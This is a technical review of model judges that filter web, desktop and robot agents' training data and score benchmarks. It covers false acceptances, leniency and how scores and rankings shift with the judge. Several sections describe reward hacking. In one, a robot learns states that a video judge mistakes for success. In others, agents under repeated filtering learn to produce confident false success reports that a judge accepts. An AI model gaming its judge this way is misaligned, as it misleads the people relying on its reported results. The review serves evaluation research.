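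Two further results make it unlikely that the gain was purely illusory. Zhou and colleagues say the improvement measured by their human labels was consistent with Claude's scores. When Qwen2VL-7B was the judge during training, the agent scored 21.7% on the test, which Claude still judged. That agent received no rewards from Claude, so it could not have learned Claude's particular weaknesses from them, although the two judges may share some.

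Another version of the agent, which acted without first writing down its thoughts, improved on the model-written practice tasks as scored by the model judge, but did much worse than the standard agent on the human-written tasks with functional checks. Because the tasks and the scoring method both changed, the agent may have generalised poorly or learned to get high scores from the judge without doing the tasks better. A developer who saw only the judge's scores on the practice tasks would have missed the problem.

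Training on individually judged steps made the agent worse than it had been before practice. Zhou and colleagues had it imitate every step that Claude marked correct, including steps from failed attempts. Claude accepted single steps too readily, but that doesn't fully explain the decline, because training on every step would leave the agent roughly where it started. The accepted steps may have been worse than the agent's average, or useless without the steps that should have followed.

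### Filtered and unfiltered data

Lù and Reddy compared training on filtered and unfiltered data. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Gemini 3 Pro's attempts and tested it on 381 WebArena tasks with functional checks.

| Training data | Trajectories | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.0% |
| Sample of accepted attempts | 285 | 32.0% |
| Sample of accepted attempts | 715 | 37.0% |
| Sample of accepted attempts | 1,430 | 40.2% |
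| All accepted attempts | 2,322 | 41.5% |
| All attempts, accepted or not | 2,999 | 37.0% |

Adding the 677 rejected attempts to the 2,322 accepted ones lowered the student's score by 4.5 points, or about 17 tasks, to the level reached with 715 accepted attempts alone. Each score has a sampling error of about five points either way, but the comparison is more precise than that suggests because both students faced the same tasks. The student trained on unfiltered data did better on the forum tasks and worse on the other four sites.

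Training on the unfiltered attempts still raised the student's score six points above its starting level. Unlike LLaVA, this student imitated a much stronger agent, Gemini, which solves 51.2% of the same WebArena tasks. Even Gemini's failed attempts probably contain many steps worth copying.

The experiment measures the harm from attempts that the judge rejected. Any failures that the judge wrongly accepted are in both training sets, so the 4.5-point difference does not measure the harm from those failures. They might do less harm than rejected attempts because more of their steps are right, or more harm because they end in a believable false claim. To measure their effect, the researchers would need to train a third student only on attempts that a functional check or a person had confirmed.

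### What the hints changed

Lù and Reddy also had the judge reassess 2,968 attempts without the task designer's hints about what success would look like, and 632 verdicts (21%) changed. In *OSReward*, simply rerunning the judges changed only 6 to 9% of verdicts.

They describe 144 of these changes as attempts that the judge accepted with the hint and rejected without it, and call them false positives that the hints helped catch. But if the judge accepted those attempts with the hint, the hints can't have helped catch them. In that case, the other 488 changes went from rejection with the hint to acceptance without it. The judge would then have accepted, without hints, about seven in ten of the attempts it had rejected with them. That would fit the leniency in other tests, but without human labels nobody knows which verdicts were right.

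Giving the judge hints had a small effect on training. A student trained on 600 attempts accepted with hints solved 37.8% of the WebArena tasks, nine more tasks than a second student trained on 600 attempts accepted without hints, which solved 35.4%. On the shopping site, the second student did better. The student in the table trained on 715 attempts, also accepted with hints, scored slightly lower than the one trained on 600 such attempts, so scores can move by about a point for reasons unrelated to the judge.

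### A correct verdict doesn't make a good lesson

Other choices in the pipeline mattered more than the judge. Removing the teacher's written reasoning from the accepted attempts lowered the student's score from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting each passage of reasoning off after 500 characters lowered it to 31.0%, the same score as with no training.

When Gemini 3 Pro had a larger budget for thinking before it acted, the judge accepted about 72% of its attempts, close to the 77% in the main dataset, and they yielded almost as many training steps. But the student trained on them solved only 24.4% of the tasks, less than before training. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher reasoned more internally and wrote down less that the student could learn from, which a judge that checks only task completion can't detect.

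Weaker teachers also produced worse students, and the judge may be partly responsible. An older student, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 36.2% when trained on data from Gemini 3 Pro and 24.9% when trained on data from Gemini 3 Flash. The judge accepted only about 35% of Flash's attempts. With the hypothetical error rates used earlier (a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.20), precision would be about 95% for Pro's data and 55% for Flash's. But Flash also produced fewer accepted steps, and probably worse ones, so these results don't show how much of the gap came from accepted failures.

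### Gains that depend on the test set

The InSTA pipeline filtered its data more strictly, keeping 7,463 of about 150,000 attempts. Trabucco and colleagues compared the judge with human labels and found that its fully confident verdicts had a precision of 0.87. At that rate, about 970 of the 7,463 demonstrations would be failures, though the pipeline's other rules may have removed some of them.

Mixing this data with human demonstrations helped most when human data was scarce. Trabucco and colleagues measured step accuracy, the share of steps on which an agent picks the right element and performs the right action on it. Adding synthetic data to 32 human actions raised step accuracy on the Mind2Web benchmark by 89.5% relative to training on the human data alone. With 256 human actions, the gain was 12.1%. Adding synthetic data to all the human training data made little difference on the official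 tests.

Trabucco and colleagues also report gains of about 150% on a more diverse test, but the test was 500 demonstrations held out from the pipeline's own output. The "right" action at each step was whatever Llama had done in an attempt that Llama then accepted. An agent trained on other demonstrations from the same source has an advantage on such a test, and at a precision of 0.87, about 65 of the 500 reference answers would come from failed attempts. They also did not train on unfiltered data for comparison, so their results show the value of the whole pipeline and not of the judge.

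A later result from the same project is more convincing. *Generated Data for Training Web Agents* reports that the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as judged by Qwen3-235B, rose from 11.5% to about 56% after training on the generated data. Three judges from other model families also found a very large improvement. If the student's real success rate had stayed at 11.5%, Qwen3-235B would have had to mark at least half of its failures as successes to produce the new score. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain without human labels or functional checks.

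### False acceptances and false rejections in simulated worlds

Games and simulated robots allow cleaner experiments because the simulator always records whether the agent has succeeded. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games where the normal reward comes rarely. They added rewards from vision-language models that convert the agent's behaviour and a written instruction into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The more similar the two lists, the higher the reward. These models' error rates may not carry over to judges, which instead read a prompt and give a verdict, but both kinds of model reward behaviour that only looks right.

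The added rewards made the agents worse in all three games. In Minigrid, where an agent has to visit objects in a given order, agents scored 24.9 with the game's own reward and 12.4 or 19.4 with added rewards, depending on which of two such models supplied them. Agents given a bonus for exploring new situations scored 55.5, but those given both the bonus and the added rewards scored 17.3 or 30.9. In Montezuma's Revenge, the models rewarded agents for falling off cliffs.

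Huang and colleagues then tested each kind of error separately by replacing the model with a program that knew the correct subgoals. One version omitted the reward for a share of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering the same share of the map. Performance fell more with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

This supports the view that false positives are more harmful, but the two versions had different numbers of errors. A game has few subgoals and many locations, so wrongly rewarding 10% of the map creates far more errors than removing 10% of the subgoals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the effect.

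There is still good reason to expect false rewards to do more harm than missing ones. An agent that misses a reward may learn the same thing from a later one, but an agent given a false reward has to abandon the behaviour it was rewarded for before it can reach the real goal. In the games, giving a reward only once, and only for a very close match, more than doubled one agent's Minigrid score, even though it probably increased the number of missed successes. The same change did slightly worse than the original reward in Montezuma's Revenge.

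### Reward without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used a judge much closer to those in web pipelines. Qwen3-VL-8B received a task description and a video of a robot's attempt, and judged whether the robot had succeeded. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and fit it in place.

The judge's rewards rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The judge often declared success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. The robot learned to produce situations that the judge mistook for success, an example of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

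Repetition explains much of the difference between this outcome and the modest harm from imperfectly filtered data. Each round of filtered behaviour cloning works like a round of selection:

1. The agent makes a mix of attempts, some of them successes, some convincing failures and some obvious ones.
2. The judge accepts each kind at a different rate.
3. The agent imitates the accepted attempts, so the kinds that the judge accepts most often become more common.
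4. The agent's next attempts start from this new mix, and the judge makes the same selection again.

If the agent reproduced the accepted mix exactly, the share of attempts of kind $i$ after $k$ rounds would be

$$x_i^{(k)} = \frac{x_i\,a_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j x_j\,a_j^{\,k}}$$

Here $x_i$ is its share before training and $a_i$ is the rate at which the judge accepts it. Because $a_i$ is raised to the power $k$, a small advantage in acceptance rate grows quickly as $k$ increases.

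The table tracks two kinds of task, both scored by the earlier invented judge, which accepts 90% of successes, half of the failures that end with a confident report, and 10% of other failures. The agent initially succeeds 20% of the time on the first kind and can't succeed at all on the second. On both, a quarter of its failures initially end with a confident report.

| Rounds | Possible task: real successes | Possible task: accepted | Impossible task: false reports | Impossible task: accepted |
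|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 34% | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 53% | 64% | 63% | 35% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 89% | 46% |
| 3 | 85% | 84% | 98% | 49% |

On the possible task, repetition helps because the judge accepts real successes more often than anything else. On the impossible task, the judge accepts false reports most often, so they become the most common result. The judge's acceptance rate more than doubles while real success stays at zero, much as it did for the robot. Real agents change far more slowly. They also learn from both kinds of task at once, so a habit of false reporting learned on impossible tasks could spread to tasks the agent could have done.

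A pipeline like Agent-as-Annotators stops after one round. The student copies any teacher mistakes that the judge missed, but the judge never evaluates the student's own attempts, so the student can't learn which mistakes the judge rewards.

Repeated filtering also amplifies mistakes that are too rare to appear in an audit. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a behaviour that the judge always accepts, and the judge accepts 10% of all other attempts. Attempts with this behaviour make up about 1% of the training data after one round of filtering and half after three. An audit of 200 attempts before training would probably not have included an example.

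Reinforcement learning can speed this up by also discouraging rejected behaviour. But repeated training doesn't always end in reward hacking. Zhou and colleagues trained their web agent over repeated rounds with an unchanging judge, and it still improved under functional checks. The agent may have avoided reward hacking because it had real successes to learn from at the start, because the judge's prompt included a warning about made-up answers, or because training stopped before false reports had time to spread. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

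### A stricter judge that misses more successes

Gumbsch and colleagues also tested how changing the judge's error rates affected the robot. They kept the judge's model the same but used three correct demonstrations of each simulated task to rewrite its instructions, penalising false positives 100 times as heavily as missed successes.

The table shows the judge's verdicts on clips from demonstrations in which the robot moves a can. The clips labelled as failures stop before the task is done.

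| Instructions | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Difference ($T-F$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% | 0.74 |
| Rewritten | 68.8% | 0% | 0.69 |

The robot learned the task better with the rewritten instructions, even though the judge missed almost a third of the successes. This suggests that false acceptances do more harm than missed successes. The evidence is more direct than that from the game experiment because it comes from a prompted vision-language judge and a policy trained on its verdicts.

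In the theory of Rad and colleagues, training improves an agent faster when the difference between the two acceptance rates is larger. This difference was slightly larger with the original instructions, so they should have produced slightly better results if the judge's errors had been random. But the judge's false acceptances followed a pattern that the robot could learn. For example, the judge rewarded the robot when it had lifted an object but not yet put it down, which is easier than finishing the task.

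Gumbsch and colleagues measured the error rates on the same few demonstrations they used to rewrite the instructions, so the rates for the new version are probably too low. All the failed clips also came from attempts that eventually succeeded. During training, the robot fails in many other ways, and the judge's error rates on those attempts could be quite different.

Their experiments also include robots trained on true rewards, which show how much performance is lost with an imperfect judge. In a second set of simulated tasks, success peaked at around 60 to 80% with true rewards. Success rates were much lower with the judge using its original instructions, and almost zero with most other reward models, including one fine-tuned on robot videos. On a real robot task, putting a lid on a pot, a policy trained with the original judge again performed substantially worse than one trained on a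 hand-written success criterion.

The web experiments have no such comparison. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lù and Reddy trained an agent on correctly filtered data or controlled the judge's false positive rate, so we can't tell from their results how much a web agent's performance would drop if that rate rose by ten points. To measure this, researchers could take tasks with reliable functional checks, build training sets of equal size in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the trajectories are failures, and train the same student on each. They would need to do this once with randomly chosen failures and once with failures that a real judge had accepted, since the robot results suggest that the two kinds could have very different effects.

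### Feedback without training

Judges can also influence an agent without changing its weights. In Reflexion, which Andrade and colleagues tested, if a judge labels a finished attempt a failure, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. In online supervision, the judge can instruct the agent to continue or go back during the attempt.

A lenient judge limits what either method can achieve, because an agent doesn't retry an attempt that the judge has accepted. On the web tasks described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 47% of the time, and as a judge with the standard prompt it caught 47% of the failures and accepted 90% of the successes. At these rates, 530 of 1,000 attempts would fail, and the judge would send back about 249 of those and accept the other 281. It would also send back 47 successful attempts, which the agent might then turn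 into failures.

If three in ten of the failed attempts that the lenient judge sent back succeeded on the second try, the agent would solve about 75 more tasks. With a judge that caught every failure, it would solve 159 more at the same rate. The real gain could be smaller than 75, because the failures the lenient judge catches are presumably the obvious ones, often on tasks the agent can't do. Andrade and colleagues report that leniency can impair both methods, and that a better-built judge raised success with Reflexion by up to 10 points.

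A wrong acceptance usually does less harm here than in training, because it affects only the task at hand. But some systems store accepted attempts in memory as notes or reusable tools that the agent uses on later tasks. A false success can then mislead the agent many times, even if the agent is never trained on it.

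## How judge errors change published success rates

Many published success rates also come from model judges, and changing the judge can move those rates by tens of points. Rosset and colleagues scored attempts on three web benchmarks twice, once with each benchmark's own judge and once with their stricter judge, the Universal Verifier. The attempts came from Fara-7B, a small web agent, and from an agent built on GPT-5.

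| Benchmark | Judge | Fara-7B | GPT-5 agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Its own | 74.6% | 90.6% | 16.0 points |
| WebVoyager | Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 71.0% | 33.1 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | Its own | 32.2% | 62.0% | 29.8 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | Universal Verifier | 15.8% | 48.6% | 32.8 points |
| WebTailBench | Its own | 39.6% | 62.5% | 22.9 points |
| WebTailBench | Universal Verifier | 23.2% | 39.9% | 16.7 points |

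Fara-7B's score fell by about half on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The GPT-5 agent stayed ahead on all three benchmarks. Its lead doubled on WebVoyager, barely changed on Online-Mind2Web and shrank by about a quarter on WebTailBench.

How much a lenient judge raises an agent's score depends on how many failures the agent has and how often the judge accepts them. This is why the GPT-5 agent's lead over Fara-7B shrank on WebVoyager but grew on WebTailBench. WebVoyager's judge accepted 60% of the Fara-7B attempts that the Universal Verifier rejected, and 72% of the GPT-5 agent's. But Fara-7B had more than twice as many rejected attempts, so the judge added 37 points to its score and 20 to the GPT-5 agent's. WebTailBench's judge accepted 25% of Fara-7B's rejected attempts and 49% of the GPT-5 agent's, a difference large enough for the GPT-5 agent to gain more.

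*Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter successor to Fara-7B scored 86.6% on WebVoyager. Fara-7B scored 12 points lower when the benchmark's own judge graded it and 49 points lower when the Universal Verifier did, so the size of the improvement depends on which judge graded the successor.

### A stricter judge can also be wrong

The Universal Verifier is also a model, so the table shows disagreements between judges, not proven errors. On two sets of human-labeled Fara-7B attempts, it accepted only 1% and 8% of the failures but rejected about a third of the successes in each set, so its WebVoyager scores are probably too low. Correcting its 37.9% score for Fara-7B gives about 55% or 49%, depending on which set's error rates are used. Correcting the 74.6% from WebVoyager's own judge in the same way gives estimates ranging from 52% to 95%.

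For the GPT-5 agent, correcting the Universal Verifier's 71.0% with either set of error rates gives an impossible success rate of more than 100%. The verifier must accept either a larger share of this agent's successes than the labelled sample suggests or most of its failures. The sample's small size may explain part of the problem, but the sample also contains only Fara-7B's attempts. Rosset and colleagues did not measure the verifier's errors on the GPT-5 agent, and the verifier runs on GPT-5.2, a model from the same family. The true gap between the two agents on WebVoyager is therefore unknown, although the GPT-5 agent is very likely better.

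Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The verifier also gives a separate verdict on process, which an agent can pass even if a login wall stops it. By that verdict, the two agents' success rates on WebTailBench were 39.6% and 63.5%, each within a percentage point of the rate from the benchmark's own judge. However, the two sets of verdicts differed on about a quarter of individual attempts.

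### Functional checks often miss successes

Benchmarks that use functional checks tend to underreport success instead. Lù and colleagues compared the official checks of five web benchmarks with expert labels. Of the attempts that passed the checks, 83.8% were real successes, a much higher precision than that of any of their judges. But the checks passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. At the 27% success rate in their data, the checks would give a rate of about 18%, and their GPT-4o judge about 32%.

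One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence, saying that Acadia National Park is the closest to Portland, fails because the check accepts only the park's name. A person or a model judge would easily see that the answer is correct.

If the checks missed the same share of every agent's successes, the scores would be too low but still comparable. On WebArena they didn't.

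| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Functional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The checks cut Claude's lead over Qwen from 22 points to one. Qwen scores higher than GPT-4o under both the checks and the judge, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher on these attempts. With fewer than 100 tasks, a nine-point difference is too small to show which agent is better in general. But all three methods scored the same attempts, so luck in the attempts can't explain why the rankings differ.

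In the table, GPT-4o also scores its own attempts. It overstated its own success rate by 8 points, Claude's by 9 and Qwen's by 19. These figures show no sign that it favoured itself. On VisualWebArena's vision-focused tasks, it overstated its own rate by 12 points, Claude's by 7 and Qwen's by 13.

The experts' labels may be too generous, since a reviewer working with Rosset disputed 8 of 30 success labels. Some of the successes that the checks seemed to miss may therefore have been failures.

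Checks on more complicated work can err in both directions. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in which the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The check compares the result with one reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scores 0 on this task and two weaker models score 1. The leading model may have made a real mistake, but a score of 0 could mean one wrong entry or no work at all.

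The same researchers, who work at Scale AI, a company that builds such checks, also tested 603 checks that coding models wrote for office tasks. The reference answers got full marks on all of them. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks, and none of the corrupted documents failed. The score stayed perfect in 25 cases. In the other 13 it fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the wrong number was only one of many items in a weighted average. Testing a check on correct answers therefore doesn't show that it will reject wrong ones. These checks were newly generated, so established benchmarks may do better.

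*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has two vision-enabled models review 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. This design can reveal successes that the benchmarks missed but not failures that they scored as successes, and the reviewers are themselves model judges.

### When a judge and a check disagree

Judges and hand-written checks both make mistakes, so agreement between them is hard to interpret. *OSReward* found that judges agreed with hand-written checks much less on the desktop than on phones or the web. In 88% of the OSWorld disagreements, the judge accepted an attempt that the check rejected.

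*OSReward* attributes the desktop shortfall to lenient judges, while acknowledging that the checks are imperfect. But errors in the checks alone could produce much the same pattern. If a perfect judge were compared with the web checks that Lù and colleagues tested, given those checks' error rates and a 27% success rate, it would agree with them on only about 85% of attempts. In four out of five disagreements, it would seem to have accepted a failure. OSWorld's checks may be better, and tests with human labels show that most judges are lenient. Both the judges and the checks probably contribute to the disagreement, in unknown proportions.

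The base rate of success also affects these comparisons. Successes were more common than failures in the OSWorld and phone attempts that *OSReward* used, so a judge that marks nearly every attempt a success agrees with the checks most of the time. On WebArena, where failures were more common, the lenient model Qwen3.5-9B agreed with the checks less often than a program that marked every attempt a failure would have.

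People could resolve much of this with moderate effort by labelling the attempts on which the judge and the check disagree. If the two agree on 75% of 1,000 attempts, labelling the other 250 would show how often each was wrong when they differed. People would also need to label a smaller sample of the agreements to estimate how often both were wrong.

### Using one judge for training and testing

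A success rate is harder to trust when the judge that scored the test also selected the agent's training data, because the agent may have learned to produce the kinds of failure that this judge accepts.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 both to filter training data and to score the trained agent in CUA-Universe, a pipeline whose agents combine mouse clicks with typed commands. GPT-5.4 judged attempts by Kimi K2.5, and the accepted ones became training data for Qwen3.5-9B. It then scored the trained agent on CUA-Verse, a benchmark of 160 tasks from the same pipeline. Shi and colleagues also tested the agent on 244 OSWorld tasks with functional checks. All the OSWorld results below come from agents that could use typed commands.

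| Agent | CUA-Verse, GPT-5.4 judge | OSWorld, functional checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.768 | 68.0% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 0.599 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 0.582 | 40.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 (source of the training data) | 0.522 | 54.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 0.330 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 0.189 | 24.6% |

The CUA-Verse scores include partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with success rates, but the order of the agents also differs between CUA-Verse and OSWorld. The trained agent beats the model it learned from on CUA-Verse, but on OSWorld it is 14 points behind that model and also falls behind EvoCUA-8B.

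This doesn't prove that the judge inflated the CUA-Verse score, because the two benchmarks use different applications and the CUA-Verse tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. Familiarity with the applications matters a great deal. When Shi and colleagues trained a version of the model on only the eight CUA-Verse applications, its OSWorld success rate rose just 3.2 points, from 24.2% to 27.4%.

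The judge's instructions could also favour agents that type commands, because the judge must treat command output as authoritative when a task produces a file. Qwen3.5-9B used no commands on CUA-Verse before training, but they made up a quarter of its actions afterwards. The commands may have helped the model do the tasks, given the judge evidence that it accepts more readily, or both.

Any inflation may be limited. In the human audit described earlier, only five of 480 accepted attempts fell short of full success, so the agent probably had few accepted failures to copy. The agent also trained on another model's attempts and never received the judge's verdicts on its own attempts. However, Shi and colleagues don't say which agent produced the audited attempts, and the judge's error rate could be higher on the trained agent's attempts.

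The OSWorld results are stronger evidence of real improvement because they come from functional checks, so the agent couldn't have raised its score by learning GPT-5.4's weaknesses. With typed commands available, the agent solved about 38 more tasks after training. Using only the screen, it solved about four more, an increase from 21.7% to 23.4% of the tasks. The gain therefore came almost entirely from using commands.

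They scored different tasks, so they can't show how much of the CUA-Verse gain was real. To find out, people would need to label a sample of CUA-Verse attempts from before and after training. If the judge accepted a larger share of the trained agent's failures than of the untrained agent's, some of the gain came from the judge's errors. Using a judge from another model family instead of human labelers would be cheaper but less reliable, because judges share many errors.

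### When rankings survive

Readers often care more about which agent is better than about exact success rates. If a judge has the same error rates for every agent and accepts successes more often than failures, its errors shrink the measured gaps between agents but don't change their true order. Sampling noise can then hide small gaps more easily, but running more attempts can fix that.

The order can change when the judge's error rates differ between agents. Suppose agent A succeeds more often than agent B, with true rates $p_A$ and $p_B$. The judge accepts the same share $T$ of both agents' successes, but accepts shares $F_A$ and $F_B$ of their failures. A stays ahead if

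$$(p_A - p_B)(T - F_A) > (1 - p_B)(F_B - F_A)$$

The left side is A's true lead, shrunk by the judge's errors. The right side is the extra credit B gets if its failures convince the judge more often than A's do. With true success rates of 50% for A and 40% for B, a $T$ of 0.90 and an $F_A$ of 0.20, B overtakes A once the judge accepts more than about 32% of B's failures, which is 12 points above the false positive rate for A.

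The WebArena results of Lù and colleagues fit this pattern. If their judge accepted 83% of each agent's successes, its average across the benchmarks, it must have accepted about 26% of GPT-4o's failures and 37% of Qwen's, a difference large enough to put Qwen ahead.

In the Universal Verifier comparison, the agents' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The gaps were large, and each benchmark's own judge was more lenient towards the stronger agent, which helped keep it ahead. This may be common, since Andrade and colleagues found that judges approve stronger agents' failures more readily. A weaker agent trained on a judge's verdicts is more worrying, because it may have learned to produce failures that the same judge marks as successes.

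Rankings of closely matched agents are the least reliable. *scBench-Long* (2026) compared model-written rubric scores with deterministic checks on 1,068 attempts at biology analyses, which involve data and code rather than screens. Attempts that passed the checks averaged 75.9% on the rubrics, compared with 58.7% for those that failed. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on the rubrics when it ran in a program called PI than in Claude Code, even though it passed more of the checks in Claude Code. Fewer than half of the attempts in the top tenth by rubric score passed the checks.

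### What a paper should report

Scores on the same benchmark can come from different judges and task setups. WebVoyager originally used GPT-4V as its judge, and Rosset and colleagues ran its judge on GPT-4o with up to 30 screenshots. *Surfer 2* (2025) kept the original prompt but took a majority vote of three GPT-4o calls, each with the last five screenshots, and sent tasks meant for Google's sites to Bing. The paper reports these changes clearly, but its score isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. A paper that changes the judge should rescore its baselines with the new judge.

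At a minimum, a paper should give the judge's exact model version, full prompt, inputs and settings, including any score threshold. Researchers should also run the judge more than once on the same attempts. *Who Grades the Graders?* reports that a production judge gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

Papers also need evidence that the judge is reliable on their own agents and tasks. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user's personal data, names its judge model and prints the full prompt, but for evidence of reliability it cites an audit from Odysseys, the benchmark that supplied the judging method. A judge that is reliable on one benchmark may not be reliable on another. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85% of attempts in its original test, which used GPT-4V, but on only 67% and 48% in the two parts of the benchmark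 by Rosset and colleagues, which ran it on GPT-4o. WebJudge's agreement fell from 86% in an earlier test to 72% and 64% on the same two parts, even though it used o4-mini each time.

The most useful addition is a human-labelled sample for each agent, drawn separately from accepted and rejected attempts, with annotators who can't see the verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of an agent's attempts. People label 100 accepted attempts and find that 85 succeeded, then label 100 rejected ones and find that 10 succeeded. The estimated true success rate is

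$$0.60 \times 0.85 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.55$$

with a margin of error of about five points. A random sample of 200 labels without the judge's verdicts would have a margin of about seven. The same labels give the judge's error rates for this agent: it accepts about 20% of failures and rejects about 7% of successes. A paper comparing two agents needs such a sample from each, and a paper about training needs one from before and one from after.

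Finally, researchers should release the trajectories with the verdicts. Nobody can later recreate the same attempts on a live website, but other researchers can rescore them from the screenshots and actions when a better judge becomes available.

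## Tests of better-built judges

A judge that reads the attempt before deciding what success requires can fit its standard to whatever the agent did. Andrade and colleagues try to prevent this by splitting the verdict into two calls to the same model, a method they call Self-Grounded Verification:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but nothing the agent did, and describes how people usually accomplish tasks of this kind.
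2. The model then receives its own description along with the whole attempt, and gives a verdict. The prompt includes a warning that the description may contain irrelevant or mistaken advice.

On the deodorant purchase described earlier, this judge noticed that the agent had never compared prices, and rejected the attempt.

Andrade and colleagues added the extra step to all 14 of their judge settings, and failure recall rose by 8 to 25 points in each. The share of successes accepted fell by 1 to 6 points in 13 settings and rose in the other. The table's middle columns average the web and desktop benchmarks, and its last column gives the calculated share of accepted web attempts that had actually succeeded.

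| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Precision, web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% | 55% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% | 60% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% | 52% → 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% | 57% → 62% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% | 72% → 79% |

In 1,000 web attempts, 530 of them failures, the extra step would cut the number of failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts from 281 to 154. It would also cut the number of successes accepted from 423 to 395. The step does more than make the judge stricter, because the gap between the acceptance rates for successes and failures, $T-F$, grows from 0.37 to 0.55 on the web tasks. The long prompt with advice for each kind of web task had left this gap almost unchanged.

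Losing some of these successes may do no harm. The new judge rejects purchases like the unsorted canvas print, which passed the functional check but which few developers would want an agent to copy.

Most of the improvement came from generating the description and the verdict in separate calls. When Andrade and colleagues asked for both in a single response, failure recall on the web tasks rose only from 47% to 49%, because the model tended to describe a standard that the attempt already met. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised recall to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the description raised it to 71%. The quality of the description mattered less. Descriptions from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still gave 69%, and descriptions with random noise added gave 68%. Combining descriptions from three model families gave the highest recall, 76%.

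Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the agent in these web attempts, so the method helps a model grade its own work. Even with the method, it accepted 29% of its own failures. Andrade and colleagues trace many of the remaining errors to perception. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, for example, information about how people usually count them doesn't correct the mistake.

The two-step judge needs one short extra call to filter finished attempts. Supervising the agent live takes more computation, because each rejection also makes the agent do more work. On VisualWebArena, the agent alone solved 45% of the tasks. An ordinary judge raised this to 46% and used 1.5 times as many tokens in total, while the two-step judge raised it to 54% and used 2.2 times as many. The judge wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of the tasks, but these rejections led to failure on only 0.8% of all tasks,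 whereas a training-data filter would have discarded the work on all 7.4%.

### A rubric with evidence for each line

The Universal Verifier by Rosset and colleagues also sets its standard in advance, but checks the attempt against it line by line. In one of their examples, the agent must find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon.

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. Here it has three criteria: identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and moving the purchase forward.
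2. The model scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, without looking at any screenshots.
3. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion, and picks out the best few for each.
4. It writes down what those screenshots show and scores the rubric again. Where the screenshots contradict the agent, the screenshots take precedence.
5. It searches the attempt for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
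6. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The two rounds of scoring help expose invented claims. In one attempt, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, though the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The search for side effects caught an agent that put a car part in the shopping cart when it had only been asked to compare shipping costs for the part.

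An early version of Rosset and colleagues' judge wrote and scored the rubric in one call. With the agent's work already in its input, the model wrote criteria that the agent had met, a problem Andrade and colleagues also ran into. Rosset and colleagues also had to stop the model from inventing requirements. In one task, a user asked for a concert listing and some songs by the performers. The old rubric included points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three items, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

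Some requirements depend on what the agent finds. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or a note that no such flight exists, the rubric marks the seat price as conditional. The verifier counts that criterion only if the screenshots show a suitable flight. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the total improvement in agreement with people.

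### Is it the design or the model?

The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, which is much newer than the models the older judges normally use. The table therefore compares the Verifier with the older designs also running on GPT-5.2, using both parts of Rosset and colleagues' benchmark.

| Judge, running on GPT-5.2 | In-house: failures accepted | In-house: successes rejected | Browserbase: failures accepted | Browserbase: successes rejected |
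|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

If an agent succeeded 20% of the time, then at the in-house error rates, 94% of the attempts the Universal Verifier accepted would be real successes, compared with about 60% for the other two judges. At the Browserbase error rates, the figures would be 68% and just over 40%.

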